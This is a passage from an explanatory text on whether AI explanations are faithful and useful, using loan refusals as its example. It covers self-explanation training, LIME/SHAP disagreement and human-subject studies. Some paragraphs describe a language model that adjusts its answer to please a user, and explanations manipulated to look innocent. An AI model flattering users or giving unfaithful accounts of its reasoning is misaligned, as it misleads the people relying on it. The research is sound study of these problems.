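Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, tried to train a model to explain itself consistently. They gave GPT-4 a question with its explanation and had it write related questions that the explanation should settle. A second model, Claude 2, answered these consistently with the explanation. They then trained a version of Llama 2 on the results. Precision rose from 66.7 to 73.3 per cent on the four training datasets and from 76.1 to 79.4 per cent on seven others.

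The method rewards agreement with the first explanation, whether or not that explanation is true. In the paper's example, the explanation "all birds can fly" leads to the training answer that penguins can fly. The model's accuracy rose slightly in the main experiment but fell when Llama 2 generated its own training data.

Training can remove a contradiction between a model's stated reason and its later decision by changing either one. Pres and colleagues tried both. When they trained a model to describe its existing behaviour better, a second model's score at using the description to predict the first model's refusals rose from 36 to 92 per cent. When they instead trained the model to behave as it had described, its failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15 to 0.5 per cent.

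For a lender, the first option means correcting the letters, and the second means changing later decisions to fit them. Only the first helps the applicant who has already been refused. With the second, the lender could consistently judge future applicants by a reason that played no part in the original refusal.

Other researchers train models to mention influences that their explanations would otherwise leave out. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In their example, someone stays late to finish a colleague's report. Adding "secretly" could change the motive the model gives from wanting to help to wanting to take credit. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if it had changed the answer, and for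 leaving it out if it had not.

In the two models Cheah and colleagues tested, the correlation between what influenced the models and what their explanations mentioned was almost zero before training and reached 0.66 afterwards. But learning to mention random inserted words helped little or not at all when the insertion was the user's opinion. A simpler kind of training taught the models to predict which insertions would change their answers, yet their explanations still failed to mention those insertions.

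In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added hints to questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. They trained the model gpt-oss-120b to mention a hint in the reasoning it writes before its answer whenever the hint made a difference. They tested it on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Before training, a second model that read the reasoning detected 12 per cent of the cases in which a hint changed the answer. After training, it detected 87 per cent, with false alarms in fewer than 3 per cent of the other cases.

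The training did not aim to stop the model from following hints. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and added that they thought it was not. After training, the model wrote in its reasoning that the answer would normally be yes but that it would adjust its response to the user's view. With similar training, a model might disclose that a loan officer's note in the file had influenced a refusal.

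The training helped much less when questions were changed in ordinary ways, improving the second model's predictions by only about two percentage points. What the model learned from hints did not carry over to these questions, and hints against an answer remained hard to detect. A refused applicant who asks what would happen with a higher income is asking about an ordinary change.

### People and machine readers

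Most of these experiments used language models as readers because it is expensive to have people read thousands of explanations. Chen, Zhong and colleagues supported this choice in 2023 by showing that GPT-4 agreed with human readers of StrategyQA explanations about as often as those readers agreed with one another. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) also used StrategyQA, and measured how much explanations improved the predictions of both machines and people.

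The weaker of two machine readers gained about 30 percentage points from the explanations, and the stronger gained about 15. Part of the gain may come from guessing more often, since the machine readers could decline to guess. Twenty-eight volunteers, who read explanations from GPT-4, improved only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent correct, a difference of 14 predictions out of 700 that could be due to chance.

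The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They always saw the explanation in the second round, so some of the increase may come from seeing the question again. Even so, the result fits Sun's warning that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model.

The volunteers' notes show how an explanation can help or mislead. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also determined the answer to the follow-up question. But one volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, reasonably inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

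The machine and human readers made the same prediction only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The result may differ from the 2023 study's because the instructions were different. In the earlier study, people judged what followed logically from the explanation, while Hong and Roth's volunteers could use any clue they liked, much as a refused applicant can when reading a letter.

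### Reasoning before the answer and reasons given afterwards

A lender could ask a language model to reason in writing before it decides or to justify its decision afterwards. It could also calculate which parts of the application had the most influence and put the result into words. In June 2026, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared these options using 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages of text. Three small language models answered the questions, and GPT-5 mini acted as the reader. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that the reader predicted exactly:

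| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

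Fluent wording was no advantage. A stiff template that quoted the most influential sentence did far better than a smooth summary, and better than the model's own justification after the fact. This counts against the view that self-explanations are the best option, because a refusal letter written after the decision is the same kind of justification.

Reasoning before the answer did best, but partly for reasons specific to this task. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the passage did not mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which almost revealed the answer to a follow-up question about when that office was founded. Such reasoning also helped the reader predict other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points for predicting Llama 3's answers and an average of 18.2 for predicting those of the other two models, so most of the benefit came from information about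 the passage.

On the StrategyQA questions, which come without a passage, neither the 2023 study nor the one in January found a clear advantage for reasoning written before the answer. The large difference in the table may therefore not apply to loan applications.

### When the reader can work out the answer alone

A machine reader that can solve the task itself may predict the model's answers without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) reports evidence of this. In the study, four language models predicted the results of models that sort texts into categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative.

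The sorting models were wrong in half of the test cases, so a reader that always gave the correct category would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, readers scored above 70 per cent when given only the task description and category names, with no explanations or examples of the sorting model's answers. To score 70 per cent, a reader has to match at least 40 per cent of the sorting model's mistakes, so many of the same cases must be difficult for both. Adding explanations changed few predictions. For one set of film reviews, readers gave the correct category almost every time, whatever else they had read.

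Poché and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the readers ignored the explanations, which may have contained little useful information. The readers were also fairly small models, and the explanations in words were not self-explanations, because they came from a different model than the one that sorted the texts. Explanations helped most with categories that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

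Researchers have tried to prevent the shortcut by replacing category names with labels such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They tested an explanation that only linked each label to its real category, with no information about how the model worked, and it beat every genuine method.

These findings most weaken the earlier scores that count correct predictions without subtracting those the reader could have made unaided. One example is the rise from 66.7 to 73.3 per cent that Chen, Singh and colleagues achieved through training. A language model made those predictions, and it may have been able to answer many of the questions on its own. The training also made Llama 2 more accurate, and therefore easier to predict for a reader who can work out the right answers, although the researchers found no correlation between the improvements in accuracy and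 in consistency.

Mayne and colleagues, and Hong and Roth in both of their studies, measured the improvement over a reader without explanations. A reader that can already answer the question correctly has less room to improve, so the shortcut would make these gains look smaller. But an explanation can also help a reader solve the task without revealing anything about the model. That would explain why a large share of the gain remained when the explanation came from a different model. Hase and Potts made the shortcut harder to use by choosing ordinary changed questions on which the reader's own answer differed from the model's. The improvement from training was small on those questions.

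A lender's decisions may be harder to guess than the tone of a film review, because an application does not show where the lender set its cutoff. A lender that tests self-explanations with a machine reader should still include many decisions that go against ordinary expectations, and record the reader's predictions with and without the explanation. It should also repeat part of the test with real applicants, since the machine readers in the January study gained at least seven times as much from explanations as the people did.

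## Does agreement between explanations show that they are right?

Data scientists often explain one prediction with two methods to see whether the reasons match. If LIME and SHAP both rank a loan applicant's debt first, a lender may feel safe writing "debt" in the letter. But a match doesn't show that the reason is right, because the methods can agree as a result of a shared flaw. Two methods can also give different reasons and both be correct, so a conflict doesn't prove that one tool is bad and a test will show which, as some people conclude, or that nobody can explain the model reliably, as others do.

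### How often explanations conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues named the problem of conflicting explanations in 2022, in the first version of *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024). They interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into conflicting explanations. The researchers recruited through the companies' explainable machine learning groups and related mailing lists, so other data scientists may compare methods less often.

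The interviewees recognised a conflict by different signs:

- The methods name different top features (21 people).
- One method finds that a feature raised the risk and the other that it lowered it (19).
- The top features come in a different order (18).
- Two features of particular interest, such as salary and credit score, swap places (16).

Almost none of the interviewees looked for a conflict in the scores themselves. All but one said that scores from different methods cannot be compared, because the methods calculate different quantities.

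### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these signs into six measures. Suppose two methods rank the refused applicant's features like this:

| Place | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt | Debt |
| 2 | Income | Account age |
| 3 | Account age | Missed payments |
| 4 | Missed payments | Income |

Four of the measures look only at the top k features, here the top three. Feature agreement is the share of them that both methods name:

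$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{k}$$

T_A and T_B are the methods' sets of top features. Both sets contain debt and account age, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both sets. Only debt does, so rank agreement is 1/3. Sign agreement counts the shared features that push the risk in the same direction. If account age raised the risk according to method A but lowered it according to method B, sign agreement is also 1/3. Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same direction, which only debt has, so it is 1/3 as well.

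The other two measures can cover all the features. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Here it is four out of six, or 2/3. Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and here it is 0.4.

A lender could therefore describe the same two explanations as two thirds or one third in agreement. Chance can also produce high agreement. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features in a dataset with only seven. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and random choices would average 0.71.

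### The experiments

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models for tables, text and images. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores from a sample of altered cases. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The tables came from COMPAS, with seven features for each defendant, and from German Credit, with twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants.

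| Model | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network for COMPAS risk groups | All 15 pairs | 10 pairs had negative rank correlations for some defendants |
| Neural network for news topics | Most pairs | Rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words |
| Image classifier, scored by region | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Image classifier, scored by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

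On both tables, the methods conflicted about as much for the neural network as for logistic regression, or more. Random forests and boosted trees have no gradients, so the researchers could compare only LIME and KernelSHAP on them. Those two methods conflicted to a similar degree for both kinds of model.

Conflicts were more common on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because German Credit has more features, and so more ways to rank them. If so, part of the gap is due to chance. Two random rankings agree on the position of one feature in seven on average when there are seven features, but only one in twenty when there are twenty.

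### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. Most of them had used explanation methods in their work. In 68 per cent of their answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to an appendix, the researchers had picked, for each pair of methods, the case where the two rankings were most alike, so participants might have reported more disagreement on typical cases.

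When two explanations conflicted, participants picked neither 38 per cent of the time. Otherwise they tended to favour the same methods, especially KernelSHAP. They said they chose a method because it was familiar, was described in a better paper, suited tabular data, or matched their intuition. None of these reasons is evidence about the model being explained. Choosing by intuition is especially risky because it favours plausible explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg warn may not be faithful. However, participants could not run the model during the exercise, so they could hardly have chosen on better grounds.

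Fourteen participants said that they met such conflicts in their own work and answered a question about how they deal with them. Half used personal rules of thumb, such as relying on a favourite method, 36 per cent had no way to decide, and only 14 per cent would measure faithfulness. The paper's summary combines the first two groups and reports that 86 per cent of participants use ad hoc rules or are unsure, but that figure represents only 12 people.

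### Why methods can differ without error

Krishna and colleagues suspect that complex models lead different methods to produce "differently false explanations". Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer another account, in which nothing has to be false. They show that eight common methods all do the same kind of thing, which is to fit a simple formula g to the model f around one case:

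$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

Here x₀ is the applicant, ξ is a random change to the applicant's data, 𝒢 is the set of simple formulas allowed, and ℓ measures how badly the formula matches the model. The methods differ in how they change the data and how they measure the mismatch. SmoothGrad adds a little noise to every feature. Integrated Gradients scales all the features towards zero together. KernelSHAP and the version of LIME that Han and colleagues study set some features to zero and keep the rest.

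The methods can give different answers even for a very simple model. Suppose a lender's model starts from a risk of 0.20 and adds 0.02 for each £1,000 of debt and 0.10 for each missed payment. An applicant who owes £20,000 and has missed one payment gets 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.70. SmoothGrad returns the model's weights, 0.02 for debt and 0.10 for missed payments, so it ranks missed payments first. KernelSHAP returns each weight times the applicant's value, 0.40 and 0.10, so it ranks debt first. Both are right, because one more missed payment would raise the risk more than another £1,000 of debt, but the existing debt accounts for more of the risk than the existing missed payment. The SmoothGrad ranking also depends on the units. If the lender recorded debt in tens of thousands of pounds, the weight for debt would be 0.20 and debt would rank first.

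A curve can have the same effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a model whose output is 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.034, so a gradient method scores the feature as nearly irrelevant. Integrated Gradients scores it 0.993, the output's whole rise from x = 0. If x were debt, the applicant could learn from the gradient that a small change in debt would barely affect the risk, and from Integrated Gradients that the debt is why the risk is high.

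Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. However well an explanation matches the model in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the gap between the model and the best simple formula. They prove this by choosing a neighbourhood that contains a bad case, which may look nothing like a real applicant. So no explanation is best everywhere, but a lender can still have one that is good for the applicants it sees.

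Explanations can also conflict when features work in combination. *GRANITE* (2026) compares SHAP with PredDiff, a method that measures how much the prediction changes when one feature becomes unknown. In the toy model, low income and high debt together add 0.10 to the risk beyond their separate effects. SHAP splits this 0.10 between them, giving income 0.15 and debt 0.25. PredDiff adds the full 0.10 to each, giving 0.20 and 0.30. Correlated features also cause conflicts because methods differ in how they fill in an unknown feature.

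### Why agreement can mislead

Methods that work alike tend to agree whether or not they are right. When Han and colleagues compared seven methods on a neural network, LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and two others gave similar explanations, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient resembled each other but not the first five. If a lender ran all seven and took a vote, the group of five would usually win. Those five votes would not be independent, so the result would reflect which methods researchers happen to have invented.

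Related methods can also share a flaw. Many of them run the model on invented applicants, some of whom could not exist, such as a person with no mortgage and three late mortgage payments. The model may behave strangely on such cases, and every method that relies on them will then be wrong in a similar way. People can also exploit such weaknesses. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers have repeatedly shown how to manipulate explanations to look almost any way someone likes while hardly changing the predictions. A lender with something to hide could present an innocent reason, and a second method with the same weakness might give the same reason.

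Tools that are faithful and answer the same question should largely agree, as FinRegLab reported for the better SHAP tools once it had grouped related features. But tools can also agree without being faithful. Günther and colleagues argue that common explanations reveal nothing certain about a model without some assumption about how simple the model is. If they are right, two matching explanations may reveal no more than one.

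Agreement between explanations of the current model also does not show that the same explanation would hold if the model changed. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), pairs of models that made the same prediction differed on at least one of their top three features 76.8 per cent of the time.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, tried to prevent conflicts by changing the model. Ordinary training minimises prediction errors. They added a penalty for conflict between two explanation methods:

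$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{errors}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{conflict}}$$

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small neural networks on three datasets to make two explanation methods, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, agree more. The setting λ determines how much agreement matters compared with accuracy. The conflict term combines two correlations, one between the methods' scores and one between their rankings.

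On new cases from the California Housing data, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87 to 96 per cent. It also rose for methods that the training had not used, from 56 to 79 per cent for SmoothGrad and LIME. The cost in accuracy was small with λ at 0.5:

| Dataset | Linear model | Network, ordinary training | Network trained for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
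| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider a loss of accuracy acceptable if the network still beats a linear model, which needs no separate explanation. On California Housing, training for agreement cut the network's advantage over the linear model by about half. When the penalty was based only on scores and not on rankings, accuracy there fell to 80.3 per cent, below that of the linear model.

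Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the training had improved the explanations or only removed a warning. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones, which carry no information, and counted how often at least one random feature appeared among a method's top five. If the networks had learned to produce meaningless explanations that happened to match, the random features should have appeared more often.

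On Bank Marketing and Electricity, the random features appeared less often or equally often with all six methods. The largest improvement was for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, from 43.1 to 0.1 per cent of cases. But on California Housing, they appeared more often with five of the six methods. The increase was less than 1.5 percentage points for four of these, while SHAP's rate rose from 8.7 to 20.4 per cent. Choosing features at random would have given a rate above 98 per cent, so the explanations had not become meaningless. However, the test detects only whether explanations include random features. An explanation could pass it and still leave out a real feature that decided the case.

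The increase in agreement between methods that weren't used in training is weaker evidence than it looks. In Han and colleagues' comparison, SmoothGrad gave similar results to the plain gradient, and LIME gave similar results to Integrated Gradients. Training that makes the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients agree more should therefore also make SmoothGrad and LIME agree more.

Part of the improvement may be real, because the training changes the model itself. The networks became closer to linear, and explanation methods are less likely to conflict when a model has fewer curved effects and interactions between inputs. But this cannot explain all of the improvement, because another training technique made the networks about as linear and hardly improved agreement.

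A lender that trains a model so that its explanations agree can no longer use agreement to check whether they are right, just as a teacher who hands out the exam questions in advance learns little from the marks. The lender has to test the explanations in some other way. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test whether people make better judgements with such a model, though they say someone should.

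### What to do when explanations conflict

Recent work mostly recommends finding out why explanations conflict before choosing between them. Sarpong and Commey advise comparing methods only when they use the same comparison group and fill in missing features the same way. They argue that otherwise a conflict reflects these choices and not the model. That goes slightly too far, because a conflict can also reflect the model. SHAP and PredDiff differ on the toy model only because income and debt have a combined effect, and without it their scores would be identical. Their conflict therefore suggests that a list of separate reasons leaves something out.

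If two estimates of the same quantity use the same choices and still differ, at least one is probably inaccurate. KernelSHAP, for example, should approach the exact SHAP scores as it samples more cases, so a lender can increase the sample and see whether the difference disappears.

*XALIGN* (2026) presents a visual tool that shows where explanations conflict. On German Credit and a meteorological dataset, KernelSHAP, LIME and TreeSHAP (SHAP for trees) sometimes disagreed on whether a range of feature values pushed the prediction up or down. *XALIGN* suggests checking such ranges for combined effects, curved decision boundaries, unstable predictions or a lack of data. The paper does not test these possible causes separately, but a lender could use them to decide which refusals a person should review.

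*GRANITE* goes further and divides the cases into regions where the methods mostly agree. In the toy model, one such region is everyone with debt above £12,000. Their average risk is 0.50, and the refused applicant's is 0.70. Only income makes a difference within that group, so SHAP and PredDiff both attribute 0.20 to income and nothing to debt. The methods now agree, but their explanation leaves out debt, which was originally the main reason. A letter that used the regional explanation would have to name the comparison group, or the applicant might think that debt had played no part.

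Another common suggestion is to measure faithfulness and keep the method with the best score, but the measures conflict as well. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that the many measures leave users unsure how to proceed, and Sarpong and Commey report that a method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another. Han and colleagues show that one reason is how the features are changed during testing. LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods in their group did best when features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when noise was added.

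Han and colleagues propose choosing methods that recover the model exactly when the model is simple. By this standard, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient suit continuous features, while LIME and KernelSHAP suit yes-or-no features. None of the eight methods meets this standard for counts, such as the number of late payments. The standard also assumes that an explanation should reproduce the model's formula. A refused applicant may care more about how much the existing debt contributed, and for that question KernelSHAP's 0.40 is more useful than SmoothGrad's 0.02.

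The lender therefore has to decide which question to answer before choosing a test that matches it. If the letter is meant to name the feature that did most to prevent approval, the lender can replace one feature at a time with a value typical of approved applicants and run the model again. In the toy model, lower debt reduces the risk from 0.70 to 0.30, and higher income reduces it to 0.43. Debt is the stronger reason on this test, although either change alone would have been enough to get the loan.

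## Do people understand the explanations they are given?

A lender can run its model to establish that high debt was the stronger reason for a refusal, but it has to test people to find out how applicants understand that reason. In such tests, many readers cannot predict what the model will do even after reading a perfectly accurate explanation, and their ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether they have understood it.

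### Three measures of understanding

Researchers ask people to rate an explanation, test whether it helps them predict the model's output, or test whether it helps them do the real task better. For example, a lender could ask applicants whether its letter explaining a decision was clear, or ask them to predict the model's decisions on other applications. It could also give explanations to loan officers and count how many of the borrowers they approve later repay.

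Ratings are cheap to collect, but they record an impression, which may not match what people can do when tested.

Prediction tests measure simulatability. Their main weakness is that someone who knows the right answer can predict an accurate model's output without understanding the model. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for a bird-identification model, participants therefore got separate scores for picking the species the model would pick and for picking the correct species. A bird expert could do well on the second and still fail to predict the model's mistakes. Prediction tests also don't show whether people correctly understand why the model behaves as it does.

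Performance on the real task is the measure closest to what a loan officer needs, but an officer who copies an accurate model without reading the explanations will also perform well. The measure can't show whether refused applicants understand their explanations, because they don't make lending decisions.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people. They conclude that every measure of behaviour they know of concerns what the right answer is, what the model will answer, or when the model is wrong. They think loan officers mainly want to know the right answer, while applicants may care more about what the model does, especially its errors. An explanation that helps one group may therefore not help the other.

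### Whether more faithful explanations help people more

Developers often rank explanation methods by computed scores for faithfulness, assuming that a higher score means a more helpful explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) tested this assumption by making explanations wrong by a fixed amount. The 200 participants, from the UK and the US, all had at least a bachelor's degree. They were shown curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into class A and class B.

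Each curve had 200 points. Most of it wandered at random, but one stretch of 30 points contained an added peak in class A or an added valley in class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily tell by eye which one mattered. A coloured band, similar to the heatmaps that feature attribution methods produce, marked the stretch that decided the class but did not show people what to look for there. No AI was involved; the researchers had set the classes themselves, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation was.

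The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw the band in the right place. For the other three, they shifted it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it covered the right stretch. Each person predicted the class of 20 curves, learning the answer after each one, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get half right.

| Share of the band in the right place | People | Correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
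|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

At 70 and 55 per cent, people did little better than chance, although more than half of the band was still in the right place. Going from 70 to 55 per cent made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more. It is still unclear whether a small error matters, because the results for 85 per cent are compatible with anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2, compared with a perfect explanation.

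Errors in the explanations reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it. With perfect explanations, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70 and 55 per cent, nobody got more than 15 right.

Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect explanations, only 12 described the rule correctly afterwards. Nine described a different pattern and two described no pattern. Some of them may have known more than they could put into words, since the shape of a curve is hard to describe.

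People's ratings of their own understanding were even less informative. Among people with perfect explanations, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 40 per cent of the 70 per cent group and 37 per cent of the 55 per cent group, who could barely predict the AI. The correlation between ratings and correct predictions was between 0.28 and 0.43 with perfect explanations and mostly close to zero otherwise.

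Suppose a lender is choosing between two explanation methods that score 0.70 and 0.55 for faithfulness. If those scores meant the same as in this experiment, most readers would learn almost nothing from either method, and the higher score wouldn't help them. Even with a perfect score, more than half of readers would be unable to predict the model well. The scores therefore don't show which method helps people, or whether either does, so the lender also has to test the methods on readers. It still needs the scores, because a refusal letter has to be accurate whether or not it helps the applicant predict the model.

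The exact percentages may not apply to loans. Most computed scores measure something other than overlap with a known region, so 0.70 on another scale could be better or worse than 70 per cent here. Every participant received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a misplaced band is worse than no explanation. The task was also harder in one way than reading a good letter, because participants had to work out for themselves what the highlighted stretch meant, whereas a lender can write that the debt was too high. If a letter only lists "debt" and "income", the applicant has to work out more of the meaning.

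### Earlier experiments on simplicity, length and method

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model whose workings they can see, as supporters of interpretable models expect. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and only some people could see its formula. Everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

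In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without a formula. Following the predictions would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants.

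The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these mistakes. The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in, and a later experiment supported this. When they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage almost disappeared. People who could see the formula also corrected the mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model.

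This is a warning for a lender that expects staff to catch errors merely because its scorecard is easy to read. The lender could ask loan officers for their own judgement before showing them the score, and flag unusual applications. However, the participants were members of the public who were new to the model, so the results provide little evidence about developers who study a model for months, as Rudin's team did when it found mistakes in its data.

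Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked which kinds of complexity make rules hard to use. They invented rules about which foods or medicines suit different aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. They recruited 900 people but excluded those who failed the practice questions and a few who took too long, leaving 367. The results therefore describe only people who can follow such rules.

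Among people who answered correctly, each newly defined concept added about six seconds to the response time, while each extra line of rules added about one. People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when it was written out in full each time. Repeating a condition in several rules had no clear effect on response time. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, probably because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed.

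Broad reason codes may also take extra effort to understand. A term such as "severe delinquency" shortens a letter, but the applicant first has to learn what it covers. Everyday words such as "debt" probably take less effort than invented concepts about aliens.

People also made more mistakes when asked whether changing an input would change the outcome than when asked to work out the outcome. A refused applicant is likely to want an answer to the harder question, so a lender may do better to answer it in the refusal letter than to print a rule and leave the applicant to apply it.

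Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared five kinds of explanation, using one model that classified film reviews and another that predicted incomes from census data. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and the final data contained 2,166 predictions. There were two tests:

- In the forward test, people studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again.
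- In the counterfactual test, people saw a case with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original case and then with one.

Because people made every prediction twice, the researchers could measure what the explanations added. They also chose cases where the model was wrong half the time, so knowing the right answer was no advantage. The table shows the change in correct predictions, in percentage points. The first two columns and the last two group the same responses in different ways.

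| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Similar case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Step-by-step changes until the output flips | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 figures are statistically significant, those for LIME on census data and for similar cases in the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance, so even these two need confirmation. The study also can't show that the other methods are useless. With margins of error of about 8 to 13 points either way, it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

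One film review shows how a correct explanation can fail. The model rated "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered review had "teary" in its place, so the anchor no longer applied and readers could not use it to predict the model's rating.

Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system reached its answer. LIME and the combination of all methods got the highest ratings, although the combination did not clearly improve people's predictions. The researchers found no evidence that people predicted better after reading explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of −3 to +5 percentage points in correct predictions.

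Many later researchers replaced human participants with language models. These are cheaper, but Poché and colleagues showed that they may predict a model without using the explanation. Other researchers compared people's predictions with computed scores. According to Baer and colleagues, Colin and colleagues found no clear link between the two when people predicted the outputs of image classifiers. But people can recognise a lot in a picture without any explanation, and the methods in such comparisons differ in how complex their explanations look. The 2026 experiment avoided both problems by using abstract curves and changing only the position of the band.

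### Explanations and what people already believe

Experiments that use aliens or abstract curves prevent participants from relying on prior knowledge, but real readers of explanations already have ideas about, for example, who repays a loan. Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation cannot help people judge whether a prediction is right unless they have such ideas.

Their argument is about someone who has already seen the prediction. Explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP derive the explanation from the model alone. If the prediction is the best the model can offer, the model contains no further information about the true answer that an explanation could pass on. In symbols, with Y for the true answer, E for the explanation, X for the case and g for the model:

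$$Y\perp E\mid X,g$$

This means that once the case and the model are fixed, the explanation carries no extra information about the true answer, so a reader with no relevant beliefs can do no better than follow the model. The result doesn't apply to people trying to guess a prediction they haven't seen. An explanation can help them even if they know nothing about the subject.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and sees a model sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of letters with sport, but it can't tell whether the connection is right.

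A loan officer reading an explanation may notice that the model relied on something irrelevant, or that it treated a higher income as a sign of greater risk, and so suspect an error. This works only if the officer's own beliefs are sound, because an officer with a mistaken belief may overrule a correct prediction when the explanation looks wrong.

Explanations can also teach people something new. One model that detects fake hotel reviews counted the word "Chicago" as evidence that a review was fake. This makes sense once the reader knows that the reviews were all of Chicago hotels, and that people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood.

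The theorem covers only explanations derived from the model. Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about errors, such as how often the model has been right when a given feature was important. This information could help even an inexperienced loan officer decide when to doubt a prediction.

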